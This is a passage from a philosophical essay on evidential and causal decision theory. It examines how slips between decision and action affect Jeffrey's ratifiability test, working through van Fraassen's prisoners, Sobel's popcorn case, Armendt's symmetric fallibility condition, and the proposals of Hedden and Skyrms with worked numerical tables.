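The case is weakest in its claim that going to the lobby would be a slip. In Sobel's first description, the signal changes the man's mind, so going would not be a slip. For the ratifiability test, Sobel has to suppose that the man's final decision to stay is still in place while he walks to the lobby. He answers that the man would go knowingly and intentionally but not deliberately, since a decision comes before every deliberate action but not before every intentional one. People do sometimes reach for another biscuit after deciding not to have one. But Sobel's case is close to the example of the person who decides to stay at home and goes to the cinema instead, which Rabinowicz found hard to understand without a change of mind.

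Suppose, with Rabinowicz, that the signal works only through the man's decisions. The 40 evenings in the middle row then move to the first row. If he decided to stay and somehow went anyway, his going would be no evidence about the popcorn and would be worth nearly -10, so staying becomes ratifiable. But going is still ratifiable. On Sobel's reading of the doctrine, both acts are choiceworthy. On the two-stage reading, the man should go, because going is worth 9 and staying about 0. So the popcorn case is a problem for ratificationism even without any suspicious slips.

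### Could he deliberate his way out of it?

A defender of the test could say that going is reasonable for a man who has decided to go, since his decision is good evidence that there is popcorn. This reply is fair if the signal made him decide, but much less convincing if he decided because he had worked out that going was ratifiable, since that calculation doesn't depend on whether the lobby is selling popcorn.

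The philosopher Ellery Eells had proposed that evidential decision theory could solve Newcomb problems by itself if the agent paid attention to his own deliberation. The agent calculates desirabilities, notices which way he is now inclined, updates his probabilities and calculates again. Eells argued that the agent's acts would eventually stop being evidence about states they don't influence. A dominant act would then have the higher desirability, so evidential decision theory would agree with causal decision theory in the prisoners' case.

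Sobel grants this for the sake of argument and says that it still doesn't help in the popcorn case. Going has the higher desirability from the start. When the man notices this, he becomes more confident that he will go, and so that there is popcorn. He ends up nearly sure of popcorn whichever act he performs. As Eells wanted, his acts are no longer evidence about the popcorn, but he has reasoned himself into believing there is popcorn without learning anything about the vendor's stock.

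In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells replied that the case is not a counterexample to evidential decision theory or to his account of deliberation. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel maintained that even ideal evidential and causal reasoners would act differently from each other in some problems without a dominant act. He added that they would hope for different things in some cases where they have no act to choose or someone else is choosing. This matters if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

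The lack of a dominant act also blocks a simple repair to ratificationism. Jeffrey could have kept his test and added that one should never choose a dominated act when one has no influence over the states. That would rule out silence for Alma, but not going for popcorn. Sobel thought Newcomb's original puzzle had misled people because its causal answer happens to be a dominant act. In his view, philosophers would probably never have proposed ratificationism if they had seen early on that dominance was incidental.

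### What the slip is evidence of

In a note, Armendt mentions another example, from Humphreys (1988), *Non-Nietzschean decision making*. It involves Klinefelter's syndrome, a condition in which a male has an extra X chromosome. Armendt says it also shows how slips between choice and act affect what evidential decision theory recommends, and he agrees with most of Humphreys's criticisms of that theory. He first worked out his own views on slips in comments on an early version of Humphreys's paper at a 1985 meeting of the American Philosophical Association.

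Alma's slip is evidence about another person's act. Boris makes his own decision, so whatever interferes with Alma must also override it. The two slips then have a common cause, and the story needs a reason why that cause is more likely than all the misfortunes that could affect Alma alone.

The filmgoer's slip is evidence about the vendor's stock. Popcorn in the lobby leads the cinema to flash the signal that sends him there, so the fact he cares about is itself a cause of his slip. The influence has to reach only one person, and it has no second decision to override. Klinefelter's syndrome is also a fact of nature, fixed long before anyone who has it makes a decision. If the slip in Humphreys's example is evidence of the syndrome, as seems likely, his case is of the same kind as Sobel's.

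So the problem van Fraassen raised with two prisoners can also arise for someone deciding alone. To exclude all such cases, a condition on slips has to cover slips that are evidence about any fact the agent cares about, including facts unrelated to other people's choices.

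## May a theory of rational choice assume that slips are random?

Defenders of evidential decision theory also had a reason to want a condition on slips. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells claims that Jeffrey's 1965 rule gives the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory, in the supposed counterexamples and in general. If he is right, the rule needs no ratifiability test. Van Fraassen's case is a problem for this claim too, because Eells's argument is about what Alma decides, while Jeffrey's rule applies to what she does.

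### Why self-knowledge should help

To explain the idea, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that someone facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her little finger if, and only if, the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so the 1965 rule favours taking both boxes.

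Real agents don't have such tickles, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has something just as useful, a "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that the agent's act and whatever it is evidence for have a common cause. He also assumed that this cause can influence a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself.

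Suppose Alma's and Boris's decisions tend to match because the same uncle taught them both how to deal with the police. If Alma has never examined her own beliefs and desires, deciding to confess would give her evidence about what the uncle taught, and so about Boris. But the uncle's teaching can affect her decision only through what she now believes and wants. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her decision gives her no further evidence about the uncle or Boris. Boris may still be very likely to confess, but he is equally likely to do so whichever decision she makes.

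David Lewis accepted that this argument works for a fully rational agent. But he objected, in a passage Huttegger quotes, that decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since the agent must weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. Armendt doubts that rationality requires so much self-knowledge. Van Fraassen's case doesn't depend on who is right, because Alma may still breathe in the gas even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

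### From decisions to acts

If Eells is right, Alma's decision is no evidence about Boris. But desirability uses probabilities conditional on her act, which may differ from her decision if she slips. Eells's defence therefore also needs a premise about slips. Humphreys, whose example involves the same gap, did not work out exactly what that premise should be. Armendt set out to do so.

Let C and S be Alma's acts of confessing and staying silent, let C\* and S\* be her decisions to do them, and let B mean that Boris confesses. All the probabilities are Alma's, once she knows her own beliefs, desires and deliberation. Eells's argument gives

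P(B | C\*) = P(B | S\*),

while the evidential theorist needs

P(B | C) = P(B | S).

Armendt's condition for getting from one to the other is "symmetric fallibility":

P(C & S\* & B) = P(S & C\* & B),

together with the same equation for the cases where Boris stays silent. In words, the combination of Boris confessing and Alma slipping into a confession must be exactly as probable as the combination of Boris confessing and Alma slipping into silence. The same must be true of her two kinds of slip when Boris is silent.

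This is enough because the cases in which Alma confesses are those in which she decides to confess, minus those in which she then slips into silence, plus those in which she decides on silence but slips into confessing. If the cases removed and the cases added contain equally many confessions by Boris, and equally many silences, then he confesses at the same rate when Alma confesses as when she decides to confess.

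Armendt's proof does the same thing in symbols. Dividing her decision to confess into the cases where she carries it out and those where she slips gives

P(B | C\*) = [P(B & C\* & C) + P(B & C\* & S)] / [P(C\* & C) + P(C\* & S)].

Symmetric fallibility lets us replace P(B & C\* & S) with P(B & S\* & C). Adding its two equations together also lets us replace P(C\* & S) with P(S\* & C). The fraction becomes

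[P(B & C\* & C) + P(B & S\* & C)] / [P(C\* & C) + P(S\* & C)].

Assuming Alma makes one decision or the other, the numerator is now P(B & C) and the denominator is P(C), so the fraction equals P(B | C). The same replacements show that P(B | S\*) equals P(B | S). By Eells's argument, the two decisions are equally good evidence about Boris, so the two acts are too.

Van Fraassen's case violates the condition. If Boris confesses and Alma has slipped, she has probably slipped into confessing, because the drug that made her talk would have made him talk too. She is unlikely to have slipped into silence, because the gas that silenced her would have silenced him too. The left side of the equation is therefore larger than the right.

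Symmetric fallibility is stricter than the evidential theorist needs. It requires the two kinds of slip to have the same total probability, so whether it holds depends on how likely Alma is to make each decision. If she is 999 times as likely to decide to confess as to decide to stay silent, she must be 999 times as likely to slip after deciding to stay silent as after deciding to confess. There's no reason to expect that. A prisoner whose only slips come from private strokes and private doses of truth drug would usually fail the condition, even though her slips are no evidence about Boris.

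In a note, Armendt gives a weaker condition that must hold if Eells's argument is to extend from decisions to acts:

P(C & S\* | B) − P(S & C\* | B) = P(C) − P(C\*).

The right side is the net amount by which slips raise or lower the overall probability that Alma confesses. The condition requires slips to change the probability by the same net amount when Boris confesses. Given that her decision is no evidence about Boris, this is both necessary and sufficient, because it means that Alma is as likely to confess when Boris does as she is in general. The prisoner with private accidents satisfies the condition, and van Fraassen's prisoners still do not. Armendt knows of no better argument for this condition than for symmetric fallibility.

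### A prisoner who is nearly sure of her decision

Breaking the condition doesn't always change the evidential theorist's advice. To see when it does, suppose that Eells's argument fully succeeds, so the prisoners' decisions are independent. A common push makes both prisoners stay silent with probability 0.01 and makes both confess with probability 0.01. Otherwise, each prisoner does what he or she decided.

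The next table compares two versions of this story. In one, each prisoner is equally likely to decide either way. In the other, each is 99.9 per cent likely to decide to confess. The counts are those expected in 100,000 repetitions.

| | Equally likely to decide either way | 99.9% likely to decide on confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Alma decides on silence and is silent | 49,500 | 99 |
| Alma decides to confess but slips into silence | 500 | 999 |
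| All cases in which Alma is silent | 50,000 | 1,098 |
| Boris confesses in those cases | 24,500 | about 98 |
| Probability that Boris confesses if Alma is silent | 0.49 | 0.089 |
| Probability that Boris confesses if Alma confesses | 0.51 | 0.999 |
| Desirability of silence | -5.41 | -1.80 |
| Desirability of confessing | -2.04 | -4.00 |

When Alma is undecided, almost all her silences are ones she has decided on, and these are no evidence about what Boris does. Because of the slips, Boris is silent with probability 0.51 if she is silent and 0.49 if she confesses, but this difference is small and confessing is still much better. When she is nearly sure to decide on confessing, deliberate silence becomes rare while the gas leaks as often as before. About 91 per cent of her silences are now slips, and in every one of those Boris is silent too. Her silence is therefore strong evidence of his,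 and the 1965 rule recommends it. The recommendation changes from confessing to silence when her chance of deciding on silence falls to about half of one per cent.

Alma's confidence about her own decision has this effect. If she is 99.9 per cent likely to decide to confess and Boris is evenly divided, silence still does better, at -1.40 against -2.02 for confessing. Near-certainty about Boris's decision doesn't have this effect while Alma is evenly divided about her own.

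This is awkward for Eells, because his defence relies on the agent getting to know her own mind. Huttegger quotes him as saying that, at the moment of choice, the probability of an act will naturally be very close to either 0 or 1. The self-knowledge that stops Alma's decision from being evidence about Boris therefore also makes her nearly certain what she will decide. If she then acted otherwise, it would probably be a slip. This is the kind of spurious correlation Skyrms thought could survive to the end of deliberation. Here it starts out too weak to matter and becomes decisive as she approaches the end.

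If Alma deliberates until she is completely certain that she will confess, the desirability of silence is undefined. Skyrms instead considers the limits that the desirabilities approach as the agent nears certainty, and he proves that these limits can't always agree with the causal theorist's values. His proof assumes that probabilities given the acts change continuously and that the agent never becomes open to a set of bets on which she is sure to lose.

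In Skyrms's example, a nice demon has foreseen the agent's act and rewards her for doing what he foresaw, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that he has foreseen correctly, so the desirabilities stay at 1 and 2 however long she deliberates. If she settles on the first act, she becomes certain that he foresaw it. A causal theorist would then value the second act at 0, while its desirability remains 2. So deliberation doesn't always make the two theories agree, even for an agent who never slips, though Skyrms allows that a defender might rule out such starting beliefs for certain kinds of rational agent.

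Alma may not get that close to certainty anyway. Suppose that she and Boris both deliberate by a rule Skyrms used elsewhere, under which an agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher desirability. If they start out evenly divided, confessing is more desirable, so they become more confident that they will confess. Once they are more than about 99.5 per cent confident, silence becomes more desirable and their confidence falls again. They settle where both acts are worth just under four years in prison. The 1965 rule ranks the acts equally there, but the causal theorist would still tell Alma to confess.

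Skyrms had found a similar stalemate in Newcomb's problem, without any slips. Huttegger thinks that an agent in that position has stopped too early. Two acts may be equally desirable and still be evidence about the state of the world, in which case she may have more to learn by examining her own attitudes. He shows that if she keeps deliberating until the acts are no longer evidence, she ends up taking both boxes. But Alma's remaining uncertainty is about the ventilation, and she can't find out whether gas is about to leak by thinking about what she wants.

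Huttegger accepts that some evidence may be unavailable to deliberation. He concludes that evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict, but only when an agent expects not to be "fully effective as an agent". Alma is such an agent, since she expects to fail one time in 100. The remaining question is whether this expectation should excuse evidential decision theory's bad advice to her.

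### Does Alma still face a decision?

Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, argued that a theory of rational choice should assume that slips are random. Eells's earlier defence had assumed that once the common cause is known, its effects are no longer evidence about each other. The 1986 paper replaces that assumption with others about rational deliberation. One of these is that the agent believes the direction of any slip to be "random with respect to the outcome". Armendt's version of symmetric fallibility uses the terms of Eells's earlier book, but he says his criticisms apply to both versions.

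Eells and Sober's claim is about what an agent must believe to treat her problem as one for decision theory, not about whether accidents really are random. If she thinks that something will make her act agree with what Boris actually does, however her deliberation turns out, there is little point in her asking which act is rational. They admit that causal decision theory may give the right answer in such a case, but they count this as an advantage only to the extent that the standards of rational decision don't properly apply there. Jeffrey later went further and denied that Newcomb problems are decisions at all.

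Armendt agrees that if only one act can result, whatever the agent decides, a theory of rational choice can't be blamed for giving her bad advice. But slips can violate symmetric fallibility without coming anywhere near this extreme. He doubts that using decision theory can be more or less appropriate in the way Eells and Sober have in mind. Even if it can, he says, evidential decision theory fails in problems where using decision theory is appropriate to a considerable degree.

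The numbers support Armendt. In the version where Alma is nearly sure of her decision, she confesses 99 per cent of the time if she decides to, and 1 per cent of the time if she decides not to. Few people have better control over what they do. Yet under the 1965 rule the value of silence is -1.8, while for the causal theorist it is about -9.9. That error of about eight years in prison is far out of proportion to a one per cent chance of losing control.

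The evidential theory's error needn't shrink as Alma's control improves, either. If the probability of each common push falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and each prisoner is 99.999 per cent likely to decide on confessing, Alma fails to carry out her decision only once in 10,000 times. The gap between the two sides of the symmetric fallibility equation for Boris's silence shrinks to about a hundredth of what it was, but silence is still worth about -1.8. On Armendt's reading of Eells and Sober, how badly the evidential theory does and how inappropriate it is to use decision theory are both proportional to how badly symmetric fallibility fails. If we measure that failure by the gap in the equation, the theory's error is not proportional to it.

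Eells and Sober could instead measure the failure by the share of slips that bring Alma's act into line with Boris's. That share is 100 per cent in both versions, which would explain why the error stays the same. But it does not measure how often her deliberation determines what she does, and that frequency was the reason for doubting that she faced a decision.

The prisoners may still have something to decide even when outside influences nearly always determine what they do. Suppose each common push has a probability of 0.45, so that the prisoners act on their own decisions only one time in ten. Deciding to confess still shortens Alma's expected sentence by between about five weeks and seven months, depending on how likely Boris is to decide to confess. She has less reason to think hard about her decision than she would in an ordinary dilemma, but she still has a reason to decide to confess.

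Another of Armendt's examples makes it hard to set such cases aside. An agent believes that space aliens influence her choices in a random one per cent of her problems. She thinks their influence doesn't depend wholly on her beliefs and desires, and that she can't detect it beforehand. Eells's defence requires her to be sure that a choice comes from her beliefs and desires alone, and she never can be. It would be absurd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to the 99 per cent of problems in which she is left alone, and she can't tell in advance which problems those are. The example is about interference with choices, but it carries over to slips. When Alma makes up her mind, she doesn't know whether the gas will leak, and she still has to decide whether to tell the police anything.

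Some philosophers have tried to get the independence Eells wanted by treating each option as an intervention, an act the agent sets independently of its usual causes. A standard axiom of causal modelling is supposed to guarantee that interventions are no evidence about anything they don't affect. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, argues that the axiom doesn't guarantee this for an agent with certain unusual kinds of evidence. Van Fraassen's case raises a simpler difficulty. If gas silences Alma after she has decided to confess, her silence isn't her intervention, so a theory that evaluates only interventions excludes slips from the start.

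Eells and Sober are right that it is odd to count the gas leak in favour of silence. Alma can't choose to be gassed, and staying silent on purpose gives her none of the reassurance that an accidental silence would have given her. But the oddity arises because the 1965 rule evaluates silence by averaging over every way she might come to be silent, including the ways that bypass her decision. She can avoid it without believing that slips are random, provided she has some way of evaluating silence as something she might decide on.

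## Does the problem disappear if we evaluate decisions instead of acts?

In Jeffrey's test, we suppose that Alma has made a decision and then rank the acts she might perform. But gas or a drug can determine which act she performs, whatever she has decided, while her decision seems to be up to her. So we could rank the decisions themselves by applying Jeffrey's 1965 formula to them. The desirability of deciding to confess is then the average value of the outcomes that might follow, including those that involve slips, weighted by their probability given that decision.

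### Why decisions might be the real options

Jeffrey's own definitions suggest something like evaluating decisions instead of acts. In 1965 he described an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Later he wrote that an option is, to a first approximation, a sentence the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. A prisoner who may be about to breathe in gas can be sure that she will decide to confess, but not that she will confess, however much she wants to.

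Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, quotes both definitions and thinks they count too many things as options. He argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do. He also requires two agents with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options, because what a person rationally ought to do should depend only on her state of mind. Ordinary acts don't meet all these requirements, so Hedden concludes that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then.

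One of his examples is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could wade across, but she seriously doubts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 0, being swept away is worth -100, and she thinks she has an even chance of making it. The act of crossing has a value of 10, because the probability that she is swept away, given that she crosses, is zero. The decision to cross has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-100) = -45, which is a much better guide to what she should do.

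Alma's case involves the opposite error. The value of crossing leaves out Jane's failed attempts, whereas the value of silence includes silences that Alma never attempted. In a similar example from Hedden, a man would rather stay at home than go to church, but he believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who oversleep. We can value staying at home at 5, church at 0 and the punishment at -100. If he is 98 per cent sure that, if he stays at home, it will be because he overslept, there is a 2 per cent chance of punishment. Staying at home is then worth 5 - 2 = 3, which is better than church, but deciding to stay at home is worth 5 - 100 = -95. Hedden thinks it is a mistake to recommend an act that looks good only on the assumption that it doesn't result from a decision to perform it. Alma's silence is such an act when it looks good mainly because the gas may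 have caused it.

The problem arises for causal as well as evidential decision theory. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes someone who will get a reward for closing his eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them on purpose. He sensibly decides to keep them open. If he did close them, it would probably be unintentional, so closing them has a high expected value on both theories. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, also argues that standard decision theory goes wrong when applied to ordinary acts, because an agent may be unable to perform an act or even to try. He proposes evaluating what he calls conditional policies instead.

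Rawling (1989) also looked for a solution in the relation between choosing and acting. His dissertation, *Choice and Action*, defends Jeffrey's theory but rejects defences like Eells's, which rely on the agent's knowledge of her own mind. He claimed that a careful analysis of choice, action and degree of belief shows that Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory both give adequate advice, so Jeffrey's needs no causal additions. The prisoners' case tests how well the distinction between deciding and acting supports such a defence.

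### How a common push cancels out

Suppose Boris decides independently of Alma, and let q be the probability that he decides to confess. Regardless of what they decided, a common push makes both prisoners stay silent with probability g and makes both confess with probability d. With the remaining probability, n = 1 - g - d, each prisoner does what he or she decided. The table shows Alma's outcome in every case.

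| What happens | Probability | If Alma decides to confess | If Alma decides on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards silence | g | -1 | -1 |
| Push towards confessing | d | -4 | -4 |
| No push, and Boris decided to confess | nq | -4 | -10 |
| No push, and Boris decided on silence | n(1 - q) | 0 | -1 |

The first two rows contribute -g - 4d to the value of either decision, so they cancel when we subtract one value from the other. Deciding to confess is better by 6 in the third row and by 1 in the fourth. The total difference is

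n × [6q + (1 - q)] = n(1 + 5q).

This is positive unless n is zero, in which case her decision makes no difference. So in this model, correlated slips alone can never make it better to decide on silence.

In the previous section, Alma was nearly sure that she would decide to confess, and Jeffrey's 1965 rule favoured staying silent (-1.80) over confessing (-4.00). If we evaluate her decisions instead of her acts, with the same beliefs, deciding to confess (about -3.97) is worth more than deciding to stay silent (about -9.84).

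The two values for silence differ so much because they average over different cases. Silence was good news mainly because it usually meant gas. Deciding to stay silent doesn't make gas any more likely than deciding to confess does, so the possibility of a leak gives it no advantage.

The value of a decision also no longer depends on how confident Alma is that she will make it, provided that the decision isn't evidence about Boris's decision or about the pushes. However sure she becomes that she will decide to confess, silence looks no better to her.

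An accident that affects only Alma cancels in the same way. A stroke would silence her whatever she had decided, and it wouldn't change what Boris does. A broken key that reversed her answer would not cancel, since it would give her the result she had decided against. That counts in favour of deciding on silence, but unless reversals are very common, it can't outweigh the cases in which everything works.

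The cancellation assumes that a push is equally likely whichever way she decides. Suppose instead that a small leak makes people drowsy before a larger one silences them, and that drowsy people tend to decide on silence. Her decision to stay silent is then some evidence of gas. If Boris is certain to have decided to confess, deciding on silence is worth -10 + 9g, where g is now the probability of a leak given that decision. Deciding to confess is worth at least -4, so g would have to be more than 2/3 for silence to be the better decision. Rare accidents therefore have small effects when we evaluate decisions, which was not true of Jeffrey's test.

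### When the decisions themselves match

Van Fraassen's prisoners think alike, though, so Alma's decision is evidence about Boris's. Suppose that their decisions always match and that each kind of push has a probability of 0.01. Alma can then expect about -1.03 if she decides on silence and about -3.97 if she decides to confess, so deciding on silence is now much better news.

The pushes still cancel, and only the match between the decisions favours silence. Let p be the probability that Boris decides the same way as Alma, whichever way she decides. Without a push, the comparison is the same as under the 1965 rule in the original dilemma, so silence is better when p is above 10/13. The frequency of gas leaks does not affect this threshold.

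The evidential theorist therefore needs a strong correlation between the decisions. Under Jeffrey's test, closely linked slips could make silence the only ratifiable decision even if Boris was 33 per cent likely to decide to confess when Alma did and 30 per cent likely when she didn't. With those figures and very rare slips, deciding to confess is worth about -1.3 and deciding on silence about -3.7.

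But the proposal also brings back the answer that Jeffrey revised his theory to avoid. Even in his original story, where slips are independent, it recommends deciding on silence. This is because ranking decisions lets Alma's decision count as evidence about Boris again, which Jeffrey's test prevented by holding her decision fixed.

A causal theorist who evaluates decisions gets a different answer. She treats q as the same whichever decision Alma makes, so deciding to confess is again better by n(1 + 5q). Hedden's account of options doesn't settle which theorist is right. He uses the evidential formula but says the difference between the two theories doesn't matter for his purposes.

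So separating choice from action isn't enough to support Rawling's conclusion that both theories advise well. The two theories agree about the prisoners if the prisoners' decisions are independent, but recommend opposite things when the decisions match. Someone who wants Jeffrey's formula to recommend confessing in that case has to explain why Alma's decision is not evidence about Boris's. Eells's argument from self-knowledge would explain this if it worked, and it would no longer need a premise about random slips.

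Sobel's filmgoer is in a similar position. Given the beliefs assumed earlier, deciding to go for popcorn is worth 9 and deciding to stay in his seat is worth about 0.03, so deciding to go still ranks higher. The hidden signal can influence what he decides, so deciding to go is good evidence of popcorn. Suppose instead that the signal could only make him go despite his decision. He would then give popcorn the same 1 per cent chance whatever he decided. Deciding to go would be worth -9.8, and deciding to stay would be worth slightly more than 0, since the signal might still make him go if there was popcorn. Ranking decisions instead of acts therefore removes only the part of the problem that depends on slips.

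### The case for deciding on silence

Some evidential theorists don't think silence is a mistake. They can agree with Jeffrey that it would be absurd to stay silent on the grounds that an accidental silence would suggest gas. Their argument for silence is that Alma's decision shows what Boris has decided. That argument would be just as strong if neither prisoner could slip, a case in which Jeffrey's test can't be applied.

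In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether an action's high correlation with something desirable is also a decent motive. He argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle this. If he is right, Jeffrey can't just assume that confessing is correct, because the evidential theorist denies it.

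A more extreme case makes the evidential view easier to appreciate. *Can you control the past?* considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs, so whatever one copy does, the other does too. It argues that each copy can in a sense "control" the other without any causal contact, as if you could move someone's arm in another room by moving your own.

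If Alma and Boris were copies like this, they could only both confess or both stay silent. The dominance argument relies partly on the outcomes in which they act differently, where Alma gets 0 or -10, but she seems to have no reason to care about outcomes she knows can't happen. Of the two that can, she prefers -1 to -4. She can also get this good news by deciding to stay silent, which she could not do in the gas case. So Hedden's complaint about acts that look good only when nobody decides on them doesn't apply.

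The causal theorist still replies that nothing Alma decides will change what Boris does. If the two are perfect copies, the evidential theorist can answer that Alma could not have decided differently unless Boris had too, so it is misleading to hold his decision fixed while varying hers. That answer is weaker if they merely think alike. If their decisions match 90 per cent of the time, Boris might confess while Alma stays silent, and it is hard to maintain that she controls him. Silence is still better news than confessing, but the evidential theorist has to defend choosing an option because it is better news, with little support from the idea of control.

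The two sides could agree about everything in van Fraassen's story, including how often the gas leaks, and still disagree about this.

### What the proposal gives up

We can't apply Jeffrey's test to decisions instead of acts. We would have to evaluate, for example, a decision to stay silent on the supposition that Alma has finally decided to confess. She can't have made both final decisions, so the combination has probability zero and the value is undefined. To rank decisions, we have to give up the test and compare their ordinary desirabilities. An agent with a finite number of options then always has a best one, which Jeffrey's test could not guarantee. Neither of Alma's decisions was ratifiable when she knew that Boris would almost certainly confess whatever she did and the pushes were as common as in the first set of figures. But deciding to confess has a desirability of about -4 for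 her and deciding to stay silent about -9.85, so she should decide to confess.

Another drawback is that "ought" no longer applies to what people do. On Hedden's view, only the decision to confess or stay silent can be rational or irrational, not the act itself. Schwarz is attracted to the idea that options are decisions but does not find it fully satisfactory. He proposes that the agent deliberate about "virtual" options, each of which corresponds to a decision she can make but does not describe that decision.

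The proposal also assumes that the agent controls her decisions. That assumption may fail for the agent who believes that space aliens influence one per cent of her choices. Armendt uses "choice" to mean the intention that someone forms at the end of deliberation, so the aliens may interfere with the decision itself, before she could slip in carrying it out.

We can extend Armendt's one-agent example to two agents. Suppose that aliens make both prisoners decide on silence in 0.5 per cent of cases, and make both decide to confess in another 0.5 per cent. Otherwise the prisoners decide independently, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to decide to confess. If Alma finds that she has decided on silence, there is about an 83 per cent chance that aliens caused it, in which case Boris has decided on silence too. Deciding on silence is therefore worth about -2.5, while deciding to confess is worth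 about -4.0. The evidential formula again favours silence, for the same reason as in the gas case.

Hedden discusses a demon who will strike an agent down if she is about to make a certain decision. He argues that the demands of rationality don't apply to such an agent because she lacks a capacity they require, so there is nothing she ought to decide. This could defend the theory in the one per cent of cases where the aliens interfere, but not in the other 99 per cent, where the possibility of aliens still raises the value Alma gives to deciding on silence.

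She could instead evaluate each decision on the supposition that the aliens have left both prisoners alone. Deciding on silence would then be worth about -9.99 and deciding to confess about -4.0. But if she may suppose this, she could just as well have supposed that there was no gas and kept evaluating acts, with the same result. "Deciding without interference" also can't be an option by Hedden's standards, because two people may have the same beliefs and desires while aliens are influencing only one of them, and only the other can decide without interference.

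## Can ratifiability be defined without reference to slips?

Ranking decisions removes the gas leak from Alma's calculation, but it also gives up Jeffrey's test. Several philosophers kept the test and changed its formula. In their versions, Alma still supposes that she will confess and checks whether confessing looks best, but she never has to imagine staying silent despite having decided to confess.

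### Why Jeffrey's formula needs slips

Jeffrey values an act by what is likely to be true if the agent performs it. If Alma tested whether confessing is ratifiable by supposing that she will confess and then valuing silence in this way, she would need the probability that Boris confesses given that she both confesses and stays silent. That probability is undefined because she can't do both. Jeffrey avoided the contradiction by having her suppose instead that she has decided to confess. She can decide to confess and still stay silent, but only if she slips.

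The value of the rejected act therefore comes entirely from slips, however rare they are.

If she can't slip, that value is undefined, and Rabinowicz concludes that her decision is then neither ratifiable nor unratifiable. This is a strange result, since a prisoner with perfect control over what she says faces the dilemma in its purest form. Skyrms finds the same problem at the end of deliberation, when the agent is certain of what she will do. The desirability of the chosen act then equals its causal expected utility, because conditioning on something already certain changes no probabilities, but the desirability of the acts she has rejected is undefined.

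### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms avoids the gap by taking the probabilities from one act and the payoffs from another. The value of an alternative b, on the supposition that the agent does a, is

U(b | a) = Σ P(S | a) × Des(b & S).

The sum runs over states that the agent can't influence. For Alma, these are Boris's confessing and Boris's staying silent. An act a is ratifiable if and only if

U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative b.

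Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of S given both b and the decision a\*. Skyrms drops b and replaces the decision with the act. Alma supposes that she confesses, notes how likely Boris is to confess in that case, and keeps that probability fixed while she works out what would have happened if she had stayed silent. The calculation needs no cases in which she decides one thing and does another.

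The value of the supposed act, U(a | a), is still Jeffrey's 1965 desirability of a, so only the alternatives get a new value.

In the first set of figures for van Fraassen's case, the prisoners' decisions match, a common push in either direction has a probability of 0.009, and each prisoner slips alone with a probability of 0.001. If Alma is also equally likely to decide either way, Boris confesses with probability 0.998 when she confesses and 0.002 when she stays silent.

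| Act supposed | Probability that Boris confesses | Value of confessing | Value of silence | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | 0.998 | -3.99 | -9.98 | Yes |
| Stay silent | 0.002 | -0.01 | -1.02 | No |

With these figures, silence was the only ratifiable decision under Jeffrey's definition, but now confessing is the only ratifiable act. With Sobel's "nearly 1" and "nearly 0", the values are about -4 against -10 in the upper row and 0 against -1 in the lower, as in Jeffrey's own story without the gas.

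The gas leak no longer affects which act is better, because it can only change the probability q that Boris confesses, and both acts in a row now share that q. Confessing is better by 1 + 5q in every row, which is positive whatever q is. Similarly, in any problem with a dominant act, that act is better than the alternatives under every supposition, so it is the only ratifiable one.

Skyrms's definition also works when Alma is confident in her decision. When the prisoners decided independently and she was 99.9 per cent likely to decide on confessing, her silence was such good evidence of gas that Boris's chance of confessing fell to 8.9 per cent. The 1965 rule compared the resulting -1.80 for silence with -4.00 for confessing. Skyrms's definition uses the same -1.80, but compares it with what confessing would be worth if Boris were still only 8.9 per cent likely to confess, which is about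 -0.36. Silence fails this test because, if a gas leak has probably silenced Boris, Alma would do even better to confess.

### Choosing the states

Jeffrey wanted a theory without causal concepts, but this definition uses one by requiring that the states be outside the agent's influence. Skyrms acknowledges that identifying these states takes causal judgment. Identifying the acts does too, since they must be propositions that the agent can make true.

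The requirement is easy to overlook in Alma's case because Boris's two acts are such obvious states. But one could also divide the possibilities into "our acts match" and "our acts differ". Together with Alma's act, these states fix her sentence just as well:

| | Acts match | Acts differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Alma confesses** | -4 | 0 |
| **Alma stays silent** | -1 | -10 |

Silence brings Alma -1 if the acts match, because Boris is then silent too, and -10 if they differ, because he then confesses.

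A match has a probability of 0.998 whichever act Alma supposes. With that probability held fixed, confessing is worth -3.99 and silence -1.02, so silence becomes the only ratifiable act. The answer is reversed even though the formula and Alma's beliefs are the same. The 1965 rule gives -3.99 and -1.02 under either partition. Jeffrey valued this partition invariance, which Skyrms's definition lacks.

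The division into matching and differing acts is wrong because Alma can influence whether the acts match. If Boris is confessing, she makes them match by confessing and differ by staying silent. This reason is causal, and it is hard to find a noncausal one to replace it. An evidential theorist might accept as states only facts for which Alma's performance provides no evidence once her decision is known. In Jeffrey's original story, Boris's act meets this condition and matching doesn't, so the condition picks the right states.

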